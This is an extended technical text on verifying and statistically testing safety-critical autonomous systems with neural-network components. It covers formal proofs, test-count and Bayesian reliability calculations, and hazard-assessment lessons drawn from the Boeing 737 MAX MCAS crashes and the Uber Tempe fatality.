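An early attempt, by Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used a *barrier certificate*. This is a function *B* of the system's state with three properties:

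- *B* is zero or negative in every possible starting state.
- *B* is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever *B* is zero, the system moves in a direction that makes *B* smaller.

The system can then never get from a safe start to an unsafe state, however long it runs, because it would have to cross the line where *B* is zero in the wrong direction. Tuncali and colleagues used this method to show that a simulated car, steered by a network with up to a thousand neurons, stays close to a straight path at constant speed. They cautioned that they had not yet tried it on a real design.

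Clavière and colleagues instead used *reachability analysis* on ACAS Xu. They counted a collision as any moment when the other aircraft is less than 500 feet away. With the drone at the origin and the other aircraft at (*x*, *y*), the requirement is

√(*x*(*t*)² + *y*(*t*)²) ≥ 500 feet

from the moment the drone detects the other aircraft at 8,000 feet until it is out of range again. The analysis works as follows:

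1. It puts a small range of starting positions and headings into a box.
2. It calculates a box that contains every position the aircraft could reach in the next second.
3. It passes that box through the network to find every advisory that the network might issue.
4. It starts a new box for each possible advisory, and merges similar boxes if there are more than five.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every box is out of range, which proves the start safe if no box has touched the collision circle.

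They divided the starting conditions into 198,764 cells, one for each combination of 629 positions and 316 headings. When they could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight smaller ones, and they could split each of those once more. The calculation took about 12 days and proved 90.3% of the starting conditions safe.

This percentage is not the probability of a safe encounter, because some starting conditions occur more often than others. The remaining 9.7% are not known to be dangerous, because the boxes include positions the aircraft can never reach, so a box may touch the collision circle when no real flight would. The unproved cells are still good places to test. Many involve aircraft approaching from the front left or front right, where the proof covered only about 75% of starting conditions, so a tester should run more simulations there than for aircraft straight ahead.

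Newer tools are faster and more general. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces CLIPPER, which solved more problems from a 2025 closed-loop systems competition than the best previous tool of its type. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists network size and the limited range of properties that tools can express among the main difficulties. For reinforcement learning, it adds the need for a correct and useful model of the environment.

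The model of the surroundings also limits the ACAS Xu proof. Clavière and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, that the drone flies at 700 feet per second and the other aircraft at 600, that the other aircraft never turns, and that the network receives exact positions. Engineers can test what happens when each assumption is broken. For example, the other aircraft could turn towards the drone three seconds after detection, or a position report could be 300 feet off. If such a test ends in a collision, the engineers have found a dangerous encounter that the proof doesn't cover, though the proof is still valid for those it does.

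## How many tests are needed

A controller that passes 20 tests in a row may simply have been lucky. To see how much luck could explain, suppose that it fails any one test with probability *p*. It then passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers choose a small probability *a* of being misled by luck, usually 0.05, and run enough tests that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no larger than *a*. Taking logarithms gives

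*n* = ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. For *a* = 0.05 and a small *p*, this is about 3/*p*. If the controller passes all *n* tests, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below *p*. This means that a controller with a failure probability of *p* or more would pass the whole series at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the controller has a 95% chance of being safe.

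| Target or result | What follows at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Target of 10⁻³ per test | 2,995 tests without a failure |
| Target of 10⁻⁹ per hour | About 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years |
| 20 successes in 20 tests | Failure probability below about 14% |
| 19 successes in 20 tests | Failure probability below about 22% |

The third row comes from solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05. The fourth row adds the chance of exactly one failure and comes from solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.05. The forest drone's 20 calm runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in seven flights.

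A network that meets the target can also fail the test. One that fails on average once in 3,000 attempts comfortably meets a target of 10⁻³, but it has only a 37% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

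Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli assume that each test takes a tenth of a second. The million years of testing would then shrink to 16 months for a system that receives one input a day. Flight control software receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it would take about as long as running it in real time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar limit with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t* hours. Showing that a program has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing.

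Fixing each fault as it appears does not avoid this problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

### What the formula assumes

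The formula requires independent tests. If the delivery drone's camera takes 30 images a second, it collects 3,000 in 100 seconds, but they might all show the same empty pad in the same light. Testers should count those images as a few descents rather than 3,000 tests.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence failure-free results justify when an assessor is not sure that the results are independent (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). As these results accumulate, the confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look like a long stretch of easy conditions, which even a poor classifier could get through without failing.

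Testers also have to sample conditions in the proportions expected in operation. If 1% of real descents take place in low sun over wet ground, about 1% of the tests should too. The network must stay the same throughout testing, since retraining can change any output. Strictly speaking, testers must restart the count from zero after every update.

Finally, someone has to recognise each failure, which is difficult when testing a runtime monitor that intervenes. If the monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and that the answer depends on the model they use.

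### Combining hazard-directed and operational tests

Tests derived from hazards deliberately violate the second assumption, because they concentrate on conditions that are rare in operation. They are good for finding faults, but their overall failure rate is not the failure rate in operation.

Giving every condition the same number of tests isn't always the best way to find the faults that matter. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with sampling tests at random from operation. Suppose there are ten conditions, a budget of 1,000 tests and one fault, which occurs in only one condition. Equal shares give that condition 100 tests. If that condition makes up 1% of operation, random sampling would give it only about 10 tests, so equal shares are better. If it makes up half of operation, random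 sampling would give it about 500 and is more likely to find the fault.

To estimate the failure probability in operation, engineers can weight the result for each condition by how often the condition occurs:

overall failure probability = Σ (share of operation × failure probability in that condition)

This example for the delivery drone's person detector is invented. A failure is a descent below the safe height with a person in the landing area. The shares are shares of descents with a person present.

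| Condition | Share of operation | Tests | Failures | Observed rate | Upper limit | Share × observed rate | Share × upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight | 90% | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.14% | 0% | 0.123% |
| Dusk | 9% | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.14% | 0% | 0.012% |
| Low sun on wet ground | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.2% | 0.020% | 0.032% |
| Total | 100% | 7,000 | 20 | | | 0.020% | 0.167% |

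Dividing 20 failures by 7,000 tests gives 0.29%, which is 14 times the weighted estimate of 0.020%. The three upper limits allow for chance variation in the test results, and each has a 1.67% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low is therefore at most 5%, so the total upper limit of 0.167% holds with at least 95% confidence.

Most of that total comes from daylight, where the detector never failed. If 30,000 daylight tests produced no failures, the total would fall to about 0.056%. More tests in low sun would hardly change the total, even though that is where the drone is dangerous. Engineers therefore need tests in rare conditions to find and fix problems, and many tests in common conditions to support a claim about all conditions together. Each dangerous condition also needs its own limit.

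The tester also needs evidence for the weights. If low sun accounts for 3% of descents instead of 1%, its contribution triples. Zhao and colleagues note that the mix of conditions can also change over time, for example when roadworks begin. Within each condition, the tests must be typical of operation. A tester who picks only the most blinding sun angles cannot use the results in this table without a further correction.

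Test conditions can also be derived from the network itself instead of from light and weather. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) study networks that detect obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. They analyse the network's layers to divide the possible images into classes, then use statistical tests to estimate the remaining error probability and an upper limit for it. This could reveal that a test set has missed part of what the network learned, which a list of weather conditions might not. But the classes alone don't show how often each kind of image will occur on a railway.

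### Splitting the target

A person is injured only if several things happen together, so engineers can divide the system's target among them. Suppose the drone may hit a person at most once in 100 million descents, or 10⁻⁸ per descent. A person is in the landing area on one descent in 1,000, and when the camera network misses that person, the separate heat sensor also misses them once in 100 times. The network may then miss one person in

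10⁻³ × 10⁻² / 10⁻⁸ = 1,000

Testers therefore need 2,995 descents with a person present, instead of 300 million ordinary ones. If all three figures come from measurements and the result should hold with 95% confidence, testing the network takes about 4,100 descents with a person present.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe calculations of this kind for automatic emergency braking. They warn that a calculation can be wrong if it ignores dependencies between the factors or uses a figure from an older system that behaves differently.

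The weak point is the heat sensor's figure, which has to apply to the people whom the camera network misses, and they may be harder to detect with any sensor. Showing that the heat sensor misses at most 1 in 100 of these people would take about 400 such cases without a miss. If the network misses one person in 1,000, producing those cases would take about 400,000 descents with people present, no fewer than testing the two sensors together would take. The reduction in testing therefore depends mostly on assuming that the sensors fail independently.

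Butler and Finelli show that assuming programs fail independently can lead engineers to badly underestimate the failure rate. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the programs were independent would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the real rate would be more than 300 times higher.

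Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour, with three camera modules that must all agree. The same caution applies to this figure, because the calculation treats redundant channels as independent.

### Sampling rare events in simulation

*Importance sampling* means running dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Each failure counts as

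probability of the condition in operation / probability of the condition in the tests

Suppose half of 10,000 simulated descents take place in low sun on wet ground, conditions that make up 1% of operation. Each failure there counts as 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02 of a failure. If the drone fails in 100 of those 5,000 runs and in none of the others, the weighted total is 2 failures in 10,000 runs, or 0.020%. Ordinary sampling would give the same estimate on average. It would be much less precise, because it would rely on about two failures instead of 100.

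Adaptive methods run a batch of simulations, find which conditions came closest to a failure, and run more like them. This can be an excellent way to find failures, but engineers can estimate a failure probability from the results only if they know, or can approximate, how likely the search was to pick each condition. The estimate also leaves out any conditions the search never tries, however dangerous they are.

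Both methods also assume that the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates are within two percentage points of each other, but reach only 83%. Most of the random error in this example comes from the 500 road scenarios, so more simulation would reduce it only slightly. More simulation also cannot remove *bias*, which is a difference between the simulator and the road.

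The comparison between the simulator and road tests becomes much weaker when failures are rare. If the road tests contain no failures, even a simulator that misses every real failure will seem to match them perfectly. Engineers then have to rely on other evidence, such as checks of the simulator's physics and camera images.

### Using earlier evidence

In a Bayesian argument, engineers start with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for what they believed about the failure rate before the tests, and update it with the results. This can reduce the number of tests needed, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the answer depends heavily on the prior when the tests produce few or no failures.

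*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits this danger. The engineers state only what their evidence supports, for example that they are 90% confident that the network meets a much stricter target than the required one. They then consider every prior that fits this statement and use the one that gives the least favourable result. After *n* tests without a failure, their confidence that the failure probability is at most *b* is at least

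*c*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

where *s* is the stricter target and *c* is their earlier confidence that the network meets it. This follows from a theorem by Salako and Muhammad. For *b* = 10⁻³ and *s* = 10⁻⁶, it gives these numbers:

| Earlier confidence in the stricter target | Failure-free tests needed for 95% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | About 2,950 |
| 80% | About 1,560 |
| 90% | About 750 |
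| 95% | None |

The saving comes from the engineer's earlier confidence, which therefore needs strong support. In the last row, an engineer who is already 95% confident doesn't need the tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90%. This figure applies only if each of the eight networks met the stricter target, which takes an enormous amount of evidence to show, and if the new network is similar to them in the ways that matter.

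Salako and Muhammad show that a single failure can permanently undermine confidence in a classifier, however many tests it later passes. Their classifier can make two kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed dangers. If the earlier evidence limits only the total error rate, a good classifier might be one that never makes one of these mistakes, so seeing that mistake even once counts too heavily against the classifier for later successes to outweigh it. Confidence can recover if there is evidence that even good classifiers sometimes make both kinds of mistake, but this can still take about a thousand times as many tests as one would estimate from a log that records only "failure". Testers should therefore record the type of every failure.

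### Proving part of the input space

If engineers can prove that the network never fails in conditions that make up 90% of operation, all the remaining risk lies in the other 10%. An overall target failure probability of 10⁻³ then allows a failure probability of 10⁻² within that 10%, and 299 failure-free tests drawn from it are enough.

The 90% must be a share of operation, whereas the figure in the collision-avoidance proof is a share of the possible starting conditions. Even a proof that covered 99.9% of operation would leave 3 million of the 3 billion hours to fly in the remaining conditions.

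Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including splitting the target, Bayesian methods and simulation. They found significant gaps or weaknesses in all ten, and none could completely replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but the calculations above support the same conclusion, because each reduction in testing depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

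### When to stop

Covering every item on a list of scenarios is a poor reason to stop, because it does not reveal how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues argue that the rule should depend on the risk that assessors are willing to accept. A workable procedure is:

1. Run the hazard-directed tests first, and correct the network until it meets the limit for each dangerous condition.
2. Freeze the network. Write down the target, the confidence, the mix of conditions, what counts as a failure and how many failures are allowed.
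3. Calculate the number of tests. If it is more than the project can afford, don't start.
4. Draw new tests from the operating conditions and run all of them.
5. Accept the network if it has no more failures than the plan allows. Otherwise, find the cause, correct it and start again with new tests.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most *p*, a test plan needs about 3.0/*p* tests if it allows no failures, 4.7/*p* if it allows one and 6.3/*p* if it allows two. Allowing a failure makes it less likely that a good network is rejected by chance, but any failure that could have killed someone still needs an investigation.

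The team must not change the plan after seeing the results. Suppose it runs 2,995 tests, sees one failure and decides to continue to about 4,740, the number for a plan that allows one. This gives a network exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, raising its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions raise it again. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. Sequential tests, which let a team look at the results along the way, avoid the problem if they are planned from the start.

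### When the target is out of reach

The project can narrow the operating conditions, for example by banning flights in low sun over wet ground. This would remove the condition with the 2% failure rate, if the ban can be enforced. A simple program could enforce it by checking the sun's position and recent rainfall, but a second network that judges the glare would need its own tests. Narrowing the conditions removes known failures but doesn't reduce the number of failure-free tests needed for the remaining flights.

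A design change, such as adding an independent backup, can make the target less strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant's protection has to make up the difference. A target of 10⁻⁴ takes 29,956 failure-free tests, which is expensive but possible. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A design with many overlapping safeguards may therefore be harder to justify than one with a single, clearly separate backup.

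If neither change is enough, Butler and Finelli see only two options, accepting a lower reliability requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they find neither appealing. Civil aviation chose the second for software and relies on development assurance, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far short of what is needed. Development assurance is weaker still for a neural network. If a network's mistake could cause a catastrophe by itself, and neither a proof nor an independent safeguard covers the hazard, the project should not use the network for that function.

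Refusing to use the network does harm if it would have prevented other accidents. An operator weighing the benefits against the risk should use the failure probability that the tests support, even if the makers expect the true probability to be much lower.

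## Finding errors in the hazard assessment

Mistakes in a hazard assessment carry over into the tests based on it. If the delivery drone's makers never thought of children running towards the pad, the drone can pass thousands of test descents without anyone checking what it does when a child appears. Investigators have found that mistakes of this kind contributed to two airliner crashes and a death during a self-driving car test.

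### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a hand-specified function that moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, and a high reading from either of two sensors could trigger it.

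A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had listed the hazard of unwanted MCAS operation up to its maximum authority (the furthest it could move the stabilizer) and classified it as major. The classification depended on four assumptions about pilots. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

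| Assumption | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | The same sensor fault also set off several alerts, and the crews reacted in different ways |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | After the Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level |
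| Pilots immediately relieve the forces by re-trimming | The crews did re-trim, but MCAS could act again five seconds later, and on the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes |
| Pilots follow the procedure they have memorised | Neither accident crew started the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first unwanted movement |

Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, regardless of the cause, which seems reasonable because a functional hazard assessment deals with effects. However, the test left out other effects of a false sensor reading, which also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude. The airline pilots therefore had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single problem presented in the simulator.

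Some tests of a hazard should therefore start from its causes. To find out how the delivery drone copes with a wrong pad position, a tester could overwrite the position in the software. Shining a bright light into the camera would reveal more, because the glare might also stop the drone from detecting people.

### When MCAS gained authority

In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aeroplane's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept its classification as major. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the limit on stabilizer movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far more than the original safety assessment document specified.

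A rough calculation shows that the pilots' reaction time, which had hardly mattered under the old limit, mattered a great deal under the new one. The first unwanted movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds. If the stabilizer moved the full 2.5 degrees in that time, it moved at 0.25 degrees per second. At that rate, it would have reached the old limit after 2.4 seconds, before a pilot who needs three seconds could react. Under the new limit, it moves 0.75 degrees during a three-second delay and 2 degrees during an eight-second delay. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the same angle has more effect at high speed. The news site Malaysiakini reports that Boeing's assessment assumed three seconds, but that two Lion Air crews, on the accident flight and on a flight the evening before, took about eight.

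Accounts differ on what Boeing tested. Boeing told the NTSB that the simulator tests included movement up to the maximum authority. The aviation site AirlineRatings says that Boeing tested neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated activations. Neither account describes a test in which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly.

Classifying the failure too low also made the error harder to find, because the lower class did not require the deeper analysis that might have revealed it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, examines the assumptions about reaction time and workload and, as quoted by AirInsight, says that the major class did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a commentary, argues that the next class up, hazardous, would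 have made a dual-channel design mandatory. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on single failures would have ruled out a design that one sensor could set off.

Engineers can avoid this circular reasoning by classifying each hazard twice, once with the assumption about pilots and once without it. If the severity is higher without the assumption, the assumption is serving as a safeguard and needs evidence that meets the requirements for the higher severity class.

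Outside review did not catch the mistake either. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the MCAS changes. FAA flight test staff knew about MCAS's increased authority, but key certification engineers said they did not. The FAA relied on manufacturers to point out significant changes, and according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. The assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. Yet the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, so a reviewer can't treat a completed process as proof that the assessment is sound.

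### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crosswalk. The NTSB's highway accident report on the crash reconstructs what the system made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
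| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the next lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

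The sensors detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, so a test that only checked for detection would have counted this as a success. The failure came later, when the system reclassified the woman. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system could have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

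Once the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that, it was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. It was too late by then, so the system planned a gradual slowdown, and the car struck her at 39 miles per hour.

This rule treats all collisions as equal, although a slower one is less likely to kill. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 miles per hour. If it had started braking then, up to its maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour. A hazard assessment that recorded impact speed, and not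 just whether there was a collision, would have shown how much the rule increased that speed.

### Safeguards that existed on paper

Uber's staff knew that people cross the road outside crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to deal with such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including its failure to classify the woman and predict her path.

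Uber had also weakened the independent safeguards that might have made the system's limitations acceptable in a test car. It had removed the second operator in autumn 2017. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

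That left a single operator, who spent about a third of the driving time looking down and was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But Uber had reason to doubt that operators would always be attentive. In the 11 months up to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. It usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation, so the real number was probably higher.

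The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for the risks of road testing. It recommended that Uber complete a safety management system. One part of such a system, *safety risk management*, determines whether safeguards need to be changed or added. Another, *safety assurance*, keeps checking whether they work. At Uber, the people who taught operators to look out for jaywalkers had information that the designers of the path predictions needed, but nobody was responsible for passing it on.

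### How complete is a hazard assessment?

Nobody has a full list of a system's hazards, so nobody can directly count how many an assessment missed. Thomas and Van Houdt's aviation trial checked analysts' findings against problems that had emerged in service. This is a better design than counting findings, which favours any method that divides one problem into several entries. But the trial's design can only measure whether analysts find hazards that have already appeared.

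Many studies that use two hazard assessment methods don't compare them. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They used SHARD, a HAZOP-like method, to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe interactions with users. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or people misreading the robot's state, not from broken parts. This supports using both methods, but it doesn't show which finds more hazards, because each had a different task. Stefanakos and colleagues also warn that SHARD depends on the analysts' creativity, and that its results lose much of their value if the finished system differs from the design.

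A project can estimate what it has missed by having two teams analyse the same system separately. If one team finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are on both lists, an estimate of the total is

*N* = *ab* / *c*

The formula biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake can also estimate how many hazards two teams have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are still missing. The teams agree on 24 of the 46, or 52%.

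The formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, and its result can be badly wrong when they aren't. Suppose a system has 40 obvious hazards, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team finds 38 hazards, and about 33 are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 44. The teams have found 43 between them, so they appear to have missed only one hazard when they have actually missed about 17. High agreement can therefore mean that both teams are missing the same hazards. A high estimate of missing hazards is a good reason to continue the analysis, even though a low one is only weak reassurance.

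The teams also need to compare severities and assumptions. Boeing had listed unwanted MCAS movement, so that hazard would have counted as found in a measure of completeness.

Engineers can use a language model as an additional analyst and test it in the same way. The answer key has to be new to the model, because a model trained on accounts of MCAS and Tempe can name those hazards without analysing anything. Testers should also run the model several times, since a hazard that appears in only one run out of ten is easy to miss. They should count the time people spend on false findings too. For example, if a model lists 200 unsafe control actions and each takes ten minutes to review, the review takes about 33 hours. If three of them are real and new to the team, that is about 11 hours per new hazard. This could be well worth the time for a catastrophic hazard, but the figure doesn't measure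 how many hazards the model and the team both missed.

### Hazard-led or exploratory testing?

The case for testing only identified hazards is that there are already too many of them. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, note that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system. They worked with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off vertically, and developed a way to rank the requirements. The ranking combines the priority of the unsafe control action with a score for the requirement, which has four weighted factors:

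| Factor | Weight | What scores highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of remedy | 0.40 | Removing the cause by changing the design |
| Regulation | 0.30 | A requirement that no existing regulation covers |
| Cost | 0.15 | Low cost |
| Time | 0.15 | Little time needed |

Chen and colleagues vary the experts' ratings in a simulation to see how stable the ranking is, and argue that this makes the ranking more objective. The simulation shows whether small disagreements affect the ranking, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

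The score also combines safety with cost, speed and regulatory coverage. If each factor is rated from 0 to 1, a redesign that removes the cause but is slow, expensive and already covered by regulation could score 0.40, while a new training notice that is quick, cheap and not covered could score 0.60. Changing each rating by 10% never reverses this order, so the simulation would show a stable ranking with the notice on top. That ranking may be sensible for deciding what to work on first, but it would be a bad basis for deciding which hazards to leave untested.

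*Exploratory testing* looks for failures outside the hazard list, because a learned component can fail on inputs that people find ordinary. An analyst may list fog and darkness but not a particular pattern of paving stones that the network misclassifies as an empty pad, so that hazard would not be ranked.

Uber's operators encountered jaywalkers while their cars were in self-driving mode, so road testing had produced the relevant information, but Uber lacked a process for turning those encounters into requirements and tests. This counts against the objection from supporters of hazard-led testing that exploration mostly repeats easy cases and that even 50,000 trips on the Tempe route did not make the system safe.

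In both investigated cases, the harm was already known. Boeing knew that the stabilizer could move when it shouldn't, and everyone knows that a car can hit a pedestrian. The mistakes were about the causes, the conditions and the safeguards. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the hazard assessment should define the harms and the pass criteria, while exploratory tests should search widely for conditions that violate those criteria. Without pass criteria, nobody can tell which of the many recordings from exploratory tests show a failure.

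There are several ways to divide the budget:

| Rule | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve a fixed share for exploration, such as 20% | Easy to plan and protect | The share is arbitrary |
| Explore more where an error would be severe and nothing else would catch it | Concentrates on the greatest danger | Fails if the severity class or the safeguard is wrong |
| Move tests to whichever kind is finding more new problems | Responds to evidence | Favours minor faults that are easy to find |

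Suppose an unlisted fault appears in one out of every 200 exploratory scenarios. The chance of finding it is 39% with 100 scenarios, 63% with 200 and 95% with about 600. If a fixed 20% of 1,000 tests were exploratory, they would therefore miss this fault more than a third of the time.

Testers can also use the results to decide whether to continue. If *k* kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in *n* exploratory tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly *k*/*n*. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it assumes that testers choose all the scenarios independently and in the same way. With eight such kinds after 400 tests, the chance is about 2%, so another 50 tests should reveal about one new kind.

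For a learned component, it seems best to run the minimum tests for each severe hazard first, then use a reserved share of the testing effort for exploration, and allocate the rest based on the results. The reserved share needs protection because a manager who is behind schedule will find it easier to cut tests that aren't required. A component with a complete, hand-written specification needs less exploration, although MCAS shows that it still needs some.

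### Feeding events back into the assessment

Engineers should update the assessment whenever a test fails, a near miss occurs, a monitor intervenes or a person takes over. For each event, they can:

1. Record what happened, which version of the network was running, and what the sensors and commands were just before.
2. Look for the failure condition on the worksheet, and add it if it is missing.
3. Compare the event with the recorded cause, severity and assumptions, including how people and backups responded.
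4. Search older recordings for similar events.
5. Correct the assessment, follow the links to the affected components and add tests.
6. Have someone outside the development team confirm that the correction works.

Teams tend to neglect the third step when nobody gets hurt. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aeroplane with the same sensor fault. They countered several MCAS inputs before they noticed that the aeroplane was trimming itself, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The NTSB says the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The flight contradicted the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem immediately, but a feedback process that only recorded faulty parts would not have captured that contradiction.

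Monitor activations can also reveal a wrong assumption about how often something fails. Suppose the assessment assumes that a drone's network proposes an unsafe command once every 100 flight hours. In 500 hours, the monitor should intervene about five times. If it intervenes 12 times, the assumption is probably wrong, because if it were correct, 12 or more interventions would occur only about 0.5% of the time. Having no interventions would be almost as unlikely, at 0.7%. The network may then be better than expected, but the engineers should check that the monitor is working.

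Once the developers have trained the network on images of a child it missed, those images are no longer an independent test. The testers should keep them to check that the failure doesn't return, and collect new images to find out whether the network also recognises other children.

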